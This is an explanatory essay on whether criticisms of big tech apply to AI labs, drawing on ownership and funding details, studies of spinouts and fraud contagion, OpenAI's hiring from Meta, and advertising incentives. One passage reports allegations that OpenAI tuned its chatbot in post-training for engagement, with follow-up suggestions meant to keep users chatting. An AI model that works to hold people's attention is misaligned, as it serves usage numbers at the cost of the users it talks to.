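# Do the critiques of big tech apply to AI labs with the same founders and investors?

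## The case against large technology firms, and who runs and funds the AI labs

"Big tech" usually means the largest consumer and cloud technology companies, mainly Alphabet (which owns Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Since the mid-2010s, scholars, regulators and former employees have criticised these companies over privacy, products that encourage compulsive use, monopoly and political power. Many now make much the same criticisms of the AI labs, the companies or divisions that train the most capable general AI models. The best known in the United States and Britain are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division and Elon Musk's xAI.

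Some AI labs are part of big tech firms, and others get some of their money from them. Critics infer from these ties that the labs have inherited incentives, meaning that a new firm faces the same pressures as an older one because it shares its people, investors, revenue model or structure. Some also give the labs an inherited reputation, trusting or distrusting them because of the record of the firms linked to them. Comparisons with the tobacco industry often follow. Defenders reply that the newer labs sell different things, have unusual forms of governance and speak openly about the dangers of their own products. It helps to judge these arguments against the original criticisms of the older firms, because critics made different complaints and named different causes.

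### The main critiques of big tech

Shoshana Zuboff, a social psychologist who taught at Harvard Business School, objects to how Google, and later Facebook, came to make money. She calls this model surveillance capitalism, and most users cannot see it happening. A company records far more about its users than it needs to run the service, uses the surplus to predict what they will do, and sells access to those predictions to advertisers. The company also gains by steering people towards the behaviour it predicted, because predictions are worth more when they come true.

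Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, became the best-known critic of companies that try to maximise engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. An app funded by advertising earns more when people spend more time on it. Harris described how designers get people to do so with endless feeds, notifications that pull them back, and rewards that arrive unpredictably, as on a slot machine. Teams of professionals work to keep people using the app even when they mean to stop.

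Lina Khan became known for a 2017 law review article on Amazon, which she wrote as a law student. She argued that US antitrust enforcers were missing the danger Amazon posed because they had come to judge companies mainly by consumer prices, and Amazon's were low. Investors had let Amazon forgo profit for years while it became the marketplace, warehouse and cloud provider its own competitors relied on. A company in that position can study its rivals' business and favour its own. Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency.

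The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow coined the word "enshittification" for the way online platforms decay. A platform first treats its users well to attract them. Once leaving would mean losing their contacts or purchases, the owners degrade the service to please advertisers and sellers. When the advertisers and sellers can't easily leave either, the owners give them a worse deal too. Doctorow thinks managers were always this greedy, and that weak competition and weak regulation let them act on it.

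An older worry is that nobody can overrule a founder who controls the company. Several technology companies have dual-class shares, which give insiders a larger share of the votes than of the ownership. Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2019 that Zuckerberg's majority of the votes had made the board more like an advisory committee. When SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, filed to list its shares, Shawn Tully (2026), an editor at *Fortune*, similarly complained that the rules favoured executives, directors and above all Musk at the expense of other shareholders.

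The final critique concerns political influence. The AI Now Institute, a US policy research group, argues in its report *Artificial Power* that the industry has weakened regulation by persuading the public that it is at odds with innovation, while seeking subsidies and government contracts to cover the risk of its investments. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they should restrain.

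### Who founded, leads and funds the labs

The same report extends these complaints to AI by naming the companies involved. In early 2023, newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic seemed about to disrupt the market. Two years later, according to AI Now, the key players had hardly changed. It listed three big tech firms (Google, Meta and Microsoft), Musk's xAI, and two newcomers with big tech money behind them: Anthropic, which Google and Amazon had funded, and OpenAI, which Microsoft had funded. The list is accurate, but the companies on it have very different ties to big tech.

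Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division are parts of big tech firms. DeepMind was founded as an independent company in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014, and its budget now comes from a parent company that earns most of its revenue from advertising. At Meta, the company's founder, Zuckerberg, makes decisions about AI himself. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) recounts how a phone call between him and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data-labelling firm Scale AI, grew into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta's finance chief warned that failure would badly hurt the company's finances. Wang joined after Meta invested $14 billion in Scale AI, according to *Meta's chief AI officer says health will define its future models* (The News International, 2026).

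xAI is a lab under a founder of other technology companies. Musk started it in 2023 with eleven researchers, several of whom came from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or OpenAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, which brought the lab, the rocket business and the social network X under one corporate roof. By the end of March all eleven had left, as The Next Web reported in *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Its name has kept moving. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*; in October Musk said that it would become SpaceXSI, because President Trump prefers the term "Super Intelligence", as Chu (2026) reported in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*.

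Musk controls xAI through SpaceX. The SpaceX executive Michael Nicolls was running the lab day to day in May, according to Wayt (2026) in *SpaceX and xAI*, but Musk was to hold about 82.4% of SpaceX's votes after its listing, according to company filing figures reported by Fortune (2026). Big tech also has a small presence, since a Google executive, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board, according to IBTimes UK in *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*.

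The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared that big tech companies like Google and Meta would steer AI towards harmful or even catastrophic outcomes, and they presented their own organisations as the ones to trust instead, according to *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026). OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015, and people who left it started Anthropic in 2021. The journalist Brian Merchant, writing for AI Now, calls Anthropic the competitor most like OpenAI in its make-up.

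Both then needed far more money than researchers could raise on their own, and big tech supplied much of it. Microsoft held a large stake in OpenAI when the company reorganised under a foundation in October 2025, The Decoder reported. In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). SoftBank completed its latest payments in October, according to the Chinese business site 每经网 (*软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%*, 2026). OpenAI raised another $11 billion in early November and plans to list its shares in 2027, according to Deutscher (*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

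Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the company's two largest backers from big tech hold stock without votes. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A body with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing.

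| Lab | Founders | Leaders in 2026 | Main owners and funders | Same founders as a big tech firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman | Hassabis | Alphabet owns all of it | No |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Mark Zuckerberg, as head of Meta | Zuckerberg; Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer | Meta, mainly from advertising revenue | Yes |
| xAI (renamed SpaceXAI) | Elon Musk and eleven researchers | Musk; Michael Nicolls as of May | SpaceX owns it | Only if SpaceX or X counts as big tech |
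| OpenAI | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and others | Altman as chief executive; Brockman as president | Microsoft, about 27% in October 2025 according to The Decoder; SoftBank, about 13% in November 2026 according to 每经网; also Amazon and Nvidia | No |
| Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues | Dario Amodei as chief executive; Daniela Amodei as president | Amazon 14.6% and Google 13.4% at listing, according to Lichtenberg; other private and public investors | No |

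Read literally, "the same founders" applies without qualification only to Meta. Zuckerberg founded the company that Harris and Hughes criticised and still runs it. Musk founded SpaceX as well as xAI, but SpaceX is not usually counted as big tech, and he bought X, the business most exposed to the complaint about engagement, years after other people founded it. He also co-founded OpenAI, so he is the only person who helped start two of the five labs. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google but not DeepMind. None of Anthropic's seven founders started a big tech firm, though some had worked at one. It would take separate evidence to show whether founders bring a former employer's practices with them.

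AI labs overlap with big tech more in their investors than in their founders. M.G. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, finds it odd that people rarely discuss big tech's growing stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler concedes that no stake gives control, but suspects that the buyers avoid control only because it would alarm regulators. In this reading, the stakes are hedges that let Amazon, Google or Microsoft profit even if its own models lose.

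### The argument, step by step

Few critics set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. The harms that critics attribute to big tech had identifiable causes.
2. The AI labs share people, money or structure with big tech firms.
3. What the labs share with those firms carries the causes of the harms.
4. Therefore people should expect similar conduct from the labs.

The critics above identify different causes. Zuboff and Harris blame advertising revenue, Khan blames control over infrastructure that rivals need, Doctorow blames captive users and a lack of competition, and Hughes blames voting control that other shareholders can't override. A company can have some of these traits without the others. Apple earns most of its money from devices and services and has no founder with special voting rights, yet the US government has sued it for monopolization. Meta relies on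 advertising, and its founder holds a majority of the votes.

The argument's weak point is that it treats any one link through "people, money or structure" as enough. Each of the five labs shares something with a large technology company, but a critique carries over only if what they share caused the particular harm. Amazon's non-voting shares in Anthropic do not make Anthropic sell advertisements, so they give no reason to expect surveillance of the kind Zuboff described. They do give some reason to expect the trouble Khan described, because Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models and offer rival models of their own. Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals while at the Federal Trade Commission, told the news site Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared. Anthropic concedes part of this in its prospectus, quoted by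 Lichtenberg, where it describes the conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

The same matching gives different results for other labs, so critics have to show each link separately at each lab. Strictly speaking, Meta's AI division inherits nothing, because it is part of the original company, with the same revenue and chief executive. DeepMind's founders came from outside Google, but the lab depends on Google's advertising income and builds for Google's products. At xAI, the strongest link is Musk's voting control, and its chatbot, Grok, reaches people through X.

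Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, avoid most of this difficulty because their argument doesn't depend on the founders' character. They say that people who sincerely feared big tech built OpenAI and Anthropic, but market pressure still led both companies to guard "future investor value rather than the public interest". They explicitly blame the system rather than the people, so replying that Dario Amodei is not Mark Zuckerberg doesn't answer them. They expect decent founders to end up in the same place. The argument's weakness is that it applies to any company that must satisfy investors, including a maker of medical scanners, so the labs' ties to Amazon or Microsoft add little to it. It also doesn't identify which of big tech's harms to expect, since the pressure to earn a return can lead to advertising in one firm and expensive software contracts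 in another. Predicting those harms requires looking at how each lab earns its money and who can overrule its managers.

### Distrusting what the labs say

Critics who make this prediction about the labs' conduct often also conclude that the public should not believe the labs' statements, especially their warnings about AI. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects to a report in which Anthropic discussed AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He compares the report to Ford publicising trucks that burst into flames, and calls the style "doom trolling", which he considers a hypocritical and cynical form of publicity.

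In July 2026, employees of AI companies organised an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced AI. Tim Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that such a scheme could make a small circle of companies indispensable both for defining the dangers and for writing the rules against them. His argument doesn't require the warning to be false, because a company can profit from an accurate one.

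A lab's business conduct doesn't settle whether it is candid. A lab could copy Facebook's whole business model and still describe its own risks accurately, while another that never sells an advertisement could exaggerate what its models can do. Someone who distrusts Anthropic and ignores what it says about self-improving AI loses one piece of evidence but gains none for the opposite view, so they still need outside tests, leaked documents or the word of people with nothing to sell.

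Some statements by a company are more credible than others. A false statement in a share prospectus exposes the company to lawsuits from investors, which one in a blog post seldom does. In March 2026, The Next Web reported Musk's admission that xAI had been "not built right the first time around". The admission was against his own interest and came weeks after SpaceX had bought the lab for $250 billion. A reader can believe a prospectus or an admission like this one without trusting the company in general.

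### The genetic fallacy, and when origin counts

Defenders of the labs can object that these criticisms judge the labs by their origin alone, which logicians call the genetic fallacy. The stock example is the chemist August Kekulé, who said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream of a snake biting its own tail. A daydream is a poor source of chemistry, but chemists confirmed by experiment that the molecule is a ring. Someone who says "Google paid for it, so it must be bad" likewise judges the source without testing the thing itself.

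Origin is fair evidence, though, when someone can explain how it bears on the question. The clearest case is when the public has to take a company's word for something it cannot check, because it is then reasonable to ask who is speaking and what they stand to gain. Origin also counts when whatever made the parent company behave badly still affects the lab. "Meta pays for this lab out of advertising revenue" describes a present fact with present effects, even though it sounds like a remark about origin.

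A lab's origin also counts when little else is known about it. A month-old lab has no record, so the average behaviour of similar firms is the best guide to how it will act. That average becomes less useful as direct facts come in, such as the lab's revenue, its voting rules and what it has done so far. If those facts captured every route by which origin could matter, learning the origin would not change the estimate of how the lab will behave. Statisticians would say that the facts screen off origin. In practice the facts are never complete, because a prospectus doesn't record people's habits and loyalties, so origin keeps some weight. That weight should be much smaller in 2026 than when these companies were new. xAI is an extreme case. Most of its eleven founding researchers came from big tech firms or other labs, but all eleven have left, so their old employers are now a poor guide to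 how the lab will behave.

The objection to judging a lab by its founders and investors also applies to favourable judgments, which people who raise it tend to forget. OpenAI and Anthropic have long received credit for being founded by people alarmed by careless corporate AI. Trusting Anthropic because its founders were worried in 2021 is the same mistake as distrusting it because Amazon invested in 2023.

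### Whether "lab" is the right word

Some critics think the term "AI labs" still reflects the companies' flattering origins. *Stop calling them labs* (sawyer, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety write, asked readers to say "AI companies" instead. Laboratories do not sell products to hundreds of millions of people, hire many lobbyists or compete for tens of billions in investment, and sawyer thinks the word makes profit-seeking corporations sound like harmless groups advancing knowledge. But sawyer would keep it for university groups and for research organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Arden Koehler commented that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, had made the switch about a year earlier.

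In *You don't have to tell them “labs”*, the writer Robin Sloan (2026) says the word evokes Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, and its Nobel prizes. Sloan grants that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each once deserved the name, but argues that a firm advertising for "Growth Account Executives" is a company, not a lab. Safe Superintelligence, a secretive firm, might still qualify, in Sloan's view. Musk, whose own company trains the same kind of model, also objects to the word. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that labs belong to universities and that his competitors are revenue-maximising corporations.

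Those who defend the word "lab" mostly accept these facts. Matthew Barnett replied to sawyer that it distinguishes the few companies that train large models from the many that build applications on top of them, and that scientific experiment is a major part of the work of training companies. JP Addison worried that "AI company" would bring to mind a firm like Palantir, which sells data software. calebp disputed that marketing explained the name, since for their first few years OpenAI and DeepMind mostly did research with no obvious commercial use, such as training neural networks to play video games. sawyer agreed that both had started as labs but said they no longer were.

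Outside that forum, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also noticed the change. He remarked that OpenAI took six months to release an iPhone app for ChatGPT, which a company that put products first would not do. He thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then moving away from being research labs focused on a speculative future.

It is harder to tell how much the word matters. Kat Woods suggested in the same discussion that "lab" might help those who warn about AI, because it makes people think of mad scientists and things that escape. David Moss said the question could be tested. Moss would have guessed that the word makes people rate the companies as safer and more responsible, but added that intuitions about such effects are not very reliable.

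## Whether founders and staff bring their old employer's practices with them

Management scholars call a founder's previous employer the parent firm and the new company a spinout. OpenAI is the parent firm of Anthropic, and Google is the parent firm of Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Scholars have tested whether spinouts resemble their parent firms, though not among AI labs. A related question is whether employees bring practices with them, since a company with no founders from Facebook can still hire hundreds of people who learned their trade there.

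Practices could pass from one firm to another in several ways. A founder who needs a rule for promotions or bonuses will probably remember one from their last job, and has little time to invent a better one. Founders also ask former colleagues for advice and hire them, and these colleagues remember the same rules. Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein (2020), in *Variation in organizational practices*, add that familiar methods reassure investors, who have little else to judge a new firm by, and that founders tend to spot business opportunities close to the ones their old employer pursued.

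Staff can also bring their old employer's measures of success. Managers who were promoted at a social network for raising the number of daily users know how to count those users and which product changes bring them back. They may well set the same target at their next company, even if they have no wish to recreate their old employer.

Founders never copy their old employer's practices completely. An engineer who starts a company may never have learned how their old employer paid its sales staff, and so has to improvise. Investors also push for practices they have seen work elsewhere.

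### Studies of parent firms and spinouts

The most direct test comes from Denmark. In 2009 the national statistics office surveyed established organisations with more than 40 employees and people who had started firms between 2001 and 2006. Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein matched 91 of the new firms to their founders' former employers. The founders and former employers had answered the same ten questions, on topics including promotion, job rotation, bonuses and the use of outside knowledge.

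The three researchers published two papers from these surveys. The first, *Falling Not Far from the Tree* (Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein, 2019), reported that the average parent firm and its spinout were more alike than about 70% of pairs of a start-up and some other established firm. If parentage made no difference, that figure would be about 50%. They estimated the extra overlap in practices at almost 10%.

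The 2020 paper gives a lower figure. There the researchers scored the similarity of every possible pair of firms with this formula:

S = (1/10) × Σ (1 − |aᵢ − bᵢ| / mᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the two firms' answers to question i, and mᵢ is the largest gap possible on that question. The score ranges from 0, for firms at opposite extremes on every question, to 1, for firms that give identical answers. The baseline score for a start-up and an unrelated established firm was 0.766. When the established firm was the start-up's parent, the score was 0.023 higher, or about 3%. The researchers called effects of this size statistically significant but "rather trivial".

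Both papers use the same 2009 surveys, so the second is not an independent check on the first. Fewer than one in five of the founders contacted replied. New firms probably do resemble their founders' old employers, but the resemblance doesn't explain most of what a new firm does.

In the first paper, the researchers found that founders mainly carried over clearly defined practices that suited a young firm. In the second, they found that firms significantly resembled their parents only in how they managed staff, not in strategy. Critics of the AI labs worry mostly about strategy, such as what a company sells and which numbers it tries to raise. But the survey is weak evidence against them, because its four strategy questions covered outside knowledge, communication and employees' autonomy, not how the firm made its money.

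The Danish results only partly support the idea that founders who quit over a disagreement build something unlike the firm they left. Founders who gave dissatisfaction with their old workplace as a reason for leaving did start firms that were less like established firms in general. But Feldman and colleagues found no evidence that these firms were less like the ones their founders had left, and wrote that such founders "cannot help themselves but to mimic the parent organization". The similarity score also doesn't show in what way a firm differs from its parent, so a founder who left because the old firm was reckless could get the same score as one who left because it was timid.

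In the 2020 paper, founders who took advice from former colleagues, or who had spent longer at the parent firm, ran companies closer to the established pattern. The start-ups also moved slowly towards the norm for their industry. A spinout that resembles its parent after ten years may therefore have inherited its parent's practices, or may have come to adopt them because both firms face the same market.

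In *Cultural Spawning*, Ahn and Greve (2025) used software to identify cultural traits in employee reviews on Glassdoor. They compared American technology start-ups with the companies the founders had left, and found that founders carry culture over. They had predicted that this effect would be stronger when founders had stayed a long time at the parent firm, and when the parent firm's culture was consistent or unusual. Their analysis showed that consistency and unusualness mattered.

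This is better evidence for the critics than the Danish surveys, since it concerns technology companies and habits that written policies don't capture. Google and Facebook were known for distinctive cultures, but so was OpenAI in 2020, when it was a small lab controlled by a nonprofit and trained some of the largest language models in the world. Ahn and Greve's findings suggest that Anthropic's founders brought a good deal of OpenAI's culture with them. The findings don't imply that Anthropic inherited the culture of Amazon or Google, which invested after it was founded.

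### How misconduct spreads between coworkers

A spinout that copies its parent's system of job rotation does little harm, but critics fear that people bring bad conduct with them. The best evidence on this concerns American financial advisers. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) asked whether advisers become more likely to cheat their clients when they work with people who have done so.

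Dishonest people may simply choose the same employers. To get around this problem, the researchers studied mergers, which give advisers new coworkers they did not choose. Suppose two firms with offices in both Boston and Chicago merge, and their offices in each city combine. Only the buyer's Boston office has a history of misconduct. The researchers can compare the acquired firm's Boston advisers, who now work beside people with a record, with its Chicago advisers, who do not. Both groups had the same employer and went through the same merger, so anything that affects the whole firm cannot explain a difference between them.

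In their 2015 working paper, Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. Advisers whose new coworkers had an above-average record of fraud were 38% more likely to commit fraud themselves over the next three years. In 5,000 simulations that randomly reassigned advisers to offices, the largest effect was less than half the real one. The researchers also found that supervisors with a record of fraud did not explain the result.

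The estimate barely changed in the published version. Two of the researchers, Dimmock and Gerken (2018), summarised it for managers in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*. They put the increase at 37% and calculated that each case of misconduct led to another 0.59 cases among coworkers. They counted only complaints that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a loss in arbitration.

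A rise of 37% is large in relative terms, but misconduct was rare. About 1.8% of advisers in the working paper committed fraud in the three years after a merger, and adding 37% to a rate like that gives roughly 2.5%. The great majority of advisers whose coworkers had a history of misconduct committed none themselves. An adviser's own history predicted fraud much better. Among those who had committed fraud before the merger, 15% did so again afterwards, compared with less than 2% of the rest.

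The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, already acts on a version of this idea. It places extra requirements on firms that employ many people from firms it has disciplined. Dimmock and colleagues mention Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage notorious for fraud. After it was expelled from the industry, many of its advisers moved to other firms, where their new coworkers soon began committing similar frauds. The regulator watches firms with such staff more closely without presuming they are guilty, which is a sensible model for anyone deciding how to treat an AI lab with many staff from a company they distrust.

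The comparison with AI labs is limited because fraud is committed by individuals against the rules, usually in secret, while maximising engagement is a lawful policy that managers set for a whole company. The study is also designed to remove the effect of firm-wide pay and targets. It shows that coworkers matter when incentives are the same, but not whether they matter more or less than incentives.

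### OpenAI's hiring from Meta

In 2025 The Information analysed LinkedIn profiles and found that about 630 OpenAI employees, roughly a fifth of some 3,000 staff, had worked at Meta. They had their own channel on the company's Slack. Fidji Simo, who had risen to head of Facebook during a decade at Meta, became OpenAI's chief executive of applications that year. At her first all-hands meeting she told staff that she did not want to repeat her time at Meta, but this did not reassure some of them.

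Other former Meta employees led marketing, recruitment and the engineering of applications at OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises the same investigation. Current and former employees told the reporters that many of OpenAI's recent projects resembled Meta's growth tactics. An internal task force asked staff in a survey whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta", and later whether it was "too much big tech".

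The most serious allegation is that OpenAI prioritized engagement metrics during post-training, the stage at which researchers adjust how a finished model deals with users. Employees reportedly saw this happen, although OpenAI had meant to keep research separate from such commercial goals. The Decoder notes that ChatGPT had also begun to answer single requests with several suggestions for what to ask next, a familiar way of keeping people in an app. This looks like the habit Tristan Harris described at the older firms.

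It is less clear that people from Meta brought the intense focus on user growth to OpenAI. The same investigation reported that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left partly because she opposed it. She resigned in September 2024, almost a year before Simo, the best-known hire from Meta, started. The pressure for growth therefore predated Simo and may be why OpenAI wanted her.

A newer count gives a smaller share. In 2026, about 10% of OpenAI's employees listed Meta somewhere in their work history on LinkedIn, according to AdExchanger's *The Great Meta Migration*, which calls this a rough gauge. The Information used a different method, so the two figures don't show a reliable trend. The smaller share also doesn't necessarily mean fewer people. If OpenAI's staff had more than doubled between the two counts, 10% would be more than 630 people. Simo stepped down over the summer to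 focus on her health but still advises the company.

The clearest sign of a transferred practice is OpenAI's tools for advertisers. OpenAI began selling advertisements in February 2026, and its head of advertising and its vice president of monetisation had each spent about twelve years at Facebook. Lara Koenig, an executive at the advertising company MiQ, told AdExchanger that OpenAI's platform looked "very, very similar to the old Meta ad manager". Koenig follows the system closely for clients, so her comparison is stronger evidence than a general remark about culture.

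It also fits the Danish research well. A tool for buying advertisements is clearly defined and suits a young business that needs revenue quickly. But advertisers use this tool, and ChatGPT's users never see it. OpenAI could copy Meta's whole system for selling ad space and still decide differently how hard to push people to keep chatting.

Hiring from Meta has evidently had different results at different companies. Pinterest brought in many Facebook employees to build its advertising business, but its audience never grew as Facebook's had, and some of them returned to Facebook. TikTok employs around 700 former Meta staff, yet AdExchanger reports that the company wants a much broader business than Meta's, including search advertising and a shop.

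Former Meta employees are also a minority at OpenAI by either count. Among the financial advisers, there was some evidence that misconduct spread more readily from the larger of two merging offices to the smaller. If only numbers mattered, OpenAI's other staff should have changed the newcomers at least as much as the newcomers changed them. This is less reassuring because several people from Meta hold senior jobs, and a head of applications can set targets for thousands of colleagues who have never worked at Meta.

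Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in the week it began testing advertisements, also compares the company with Facebook but does not blame former Facebook staff. In a *New York Times* essay that DT Next republished, Hitzig recalls that Facebook promised users a vote on policy changes and later abolished the votes. Hitzig attributes this to an advertising model that rewarded engagement, and expects the same pressure to weaken OpenAI's rules. On this view, OpenAI would be moving towards Facebook's conduct even if it had never hired anyone from Meta.

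Staff also move from OpenAI to Meta. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a dozen OpenAI employees joined Meta's AI unit within two months in 2025. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became its chief scientist. In August 2026 Meta hired Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for Murati's start-up and then returned to OpenAI (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). If former Meta employees make OpenAI more like Meta, then these researchers should also make Meta's lab more like OpenAI. When researchers change employers this often, any one past employer is weak evidence of how they will behave at the next.

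### The splits that produced Anthropic and Character.AI

Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and became one of the main figures behind its language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. By the end of 2020 he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues had left to start Anthropic. He says he left because he stopped trusting OpenAI's leaders. In an interview that The Decoder summarised, he said that technical disagreements were not the reason. Although he led the GPT-3 project, OpenAI's top leaders made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and when to release models. In June 2026 he said that there was no point in arguing "when you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them" (Business Today, 2026).

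Amodei has an interest in this version because Anthropic's brand depends on being the safer company. According to a *Wall Street Journal* account carried by To Vima, he and his co-founders did have concerns about safety, but they were also competing with colleagues over power and credit. The Decoder, drawing on the same reporting, says Amodei tried to limit the influence of Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, over the language models. Amodei also felt overlooked, such as when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

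The founders' concern about safety could be real even though their motives were mixed. But more authority at OpenAI would have settled some of their complaints, so their leaving over safety is weaker evidence that they will run a safer company. Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. The company adopted an unusual form of control and declined to put advertisements in its chatbot. It also kept OpenAI's basic approach of training ever larger models and selling access to them, which is roughly what the Danish research would lead one to expect of founders who leave after a quarrel.

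Anthropic also still faces the pressures its founders objected to at OpenAI. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted in February 2026 that the company struggles to balance safety with profits. His admission suggests that the founders' intentions still conflict with the company's incentives, more than five years after the split.

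Character.AI seems to have come from the opposite complaint, that the parent firm was too cautious. *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru* (Haranas, 2026) recounts that Noam Shazeer, one of Google's first few hundred employees, left in 2021 to lead Character.AI. The usual story is that he and his co-founder, Daniel De Freitas, were tired of Google's reluctance to release a chatbot they had built there. If so, they took Google's technical knowledge with them but not its caution. Families later sued Character.AI over harm to teenagers.

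Contrary to the critics' usual argument, inheriting a big tech company's practices can make a lab more cautious. A spinout that had kept Google's habits would have been slower to release a chatbot to the public. Critics sometimes forget that large companies have lawyers, review committees and a reputation to lose, and that a founder can leave all of these behind.

Shazeer's later career makes it even harder to judge a lab by where its people came from. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, along with key members of his team and the start-up's technology. He then helped lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, before OpenAI hired him in June 2026. A critic judging OpenAI by his past would have to decide whether to expect Google's caution from him or Character.AI's lack of it.

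Both cases fit the finding that founders who leave over a disagreement tend to build something more unusual. But an outsider can't infer from that finding, or from the split itself, whether the new firm will be more or less careful than the old one. Judging that requires knowing what the founders disagreed about, preferably from a source other than the founders.

### How much an old employer should change an estimate

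An example with invented numbers helps show how far we can rely on this kind of evidence. Suppose 30% of the companies comparable to a certain lab behave badly. The odds that this lab will behave badly are then 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

Suppose that many of the lab's staff came from a company with a poor record, and that this is 1.5 times as common among firms that behave badly as among firms that behave well. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, is then to multiply the odds that the lab behaves badly by 1.5. Suppose also that the lab's revenue model rewards the bad behaviour, and that such models are four times as common among the badly behaved firms. The table shows the updated probability for each piece of evidence alone and for both together.

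| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability of bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.43 | 30% |
| Staff from a company with a poor record | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% |
| Revenue model that rewards bad behaviour | 4 | 1.71 | 63% |
| Both, if they are independent | 6 | 2.57 | 72% |

The multiplier for staff is plausible. In the working paper by Dimmock and colleagues, having coworkers with a history of misconduct multiplied an adviser's odds of committing fraud by about 1.4, which would raise a 30% probability to a little over 37%. But that figure describes individuals in one industry and is not a measurement of AI labs.

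Multiplying the two numbers is correct only if, among well-behaved firms, those with the risky revenue model are no more likely than the others to have hired from the criticised company, and the same is true among badly behaved firms. This condition fails when a lab hires people from Meta to sell advertising. The hiring is then largely a consequence of the revenue model, so counting it in full counts the advertising twice.

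In the extreme case, every firm that sells advertising hires from Meta, whether it later behaves well or badly. Someone who already knows the lab sells advertising then learns nothing from its staff list, so the estimate stays at 63%. If the staff list adds a little, making the second multiplier 1.1 instead of 1.5, the estimate rises only to 65%.

Before OpenAI sold any advertisements, people in the advertising industry rightly took Simo's appointment as a sign of the company's plans. The appointment is less useful as evidence now, because since February 2026 anyone can look at the advertisements directly.

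A link between staff and revenue can also increase the harm by more than multiplication suggests. Experienced people might make an advertising business much better at holding users' attention than beginners would, and the combination would then be more harmful than either part alone. How far this applies to OpenAI depends on what its former Meta employees do there. Someone who decides that the product should be judged by daily visits has far more say over how ChatGPT treats its users than someone who builds tools for advertisers.

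## Advertising, subscriptions and the pull towards engagement

In the usual account of how advertising shaped social media, revenue grows with the time people spend on the app, which is the incentive Harris described. Managers then judge product teams by that time, or by a similar measure such as daily visits, and the teams adjust the product until the number rises.

In 2012 YouTube stopped recommending videos mainly by clicks and began to favour those that people watched for longer. Its managers set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which the site reached in 2016. Engineers make many of their adjustments through A/B tests, in which they show two versions of a feature to randomly chosen groups and keep the one that scores better. A feature chosen this way can cause harm without anyone intending it or knowing why that version scored better.

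The score can also reward things its designers did not want. In 2018 Facebook began ranking posts with a points system meant to encourage conversation between friends. According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like was worth one point and a substantial comment was worth thirty. Angry posts attract many comments, and Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier to suit the formula. Plaintiffs are now suing over design choices of this kind.

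Only the first of these steps requires advertising. A company without a single advertiser can still reward its teams for daily visits.

### Why the cost of an answer matters

A social network can show someone another hundred posts at almost no cost, but a chatbot has to compute each answer on expensive chips. Suppose a user asks for n answers in a month and each costs the company c. The company's profit from that user depends on how it charges.

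| Way of charging | Monthly profit from one user | Effect of one more answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription with fee F | F − cn | Loses c |
| Price of p for each answer | (p − c)n | Gains p − c |
| Free, without advertisements | −cn | Loses c |
| Free, with advertisements earning a per answer | (a − c)n | Gains a − c, if a is larger than c |

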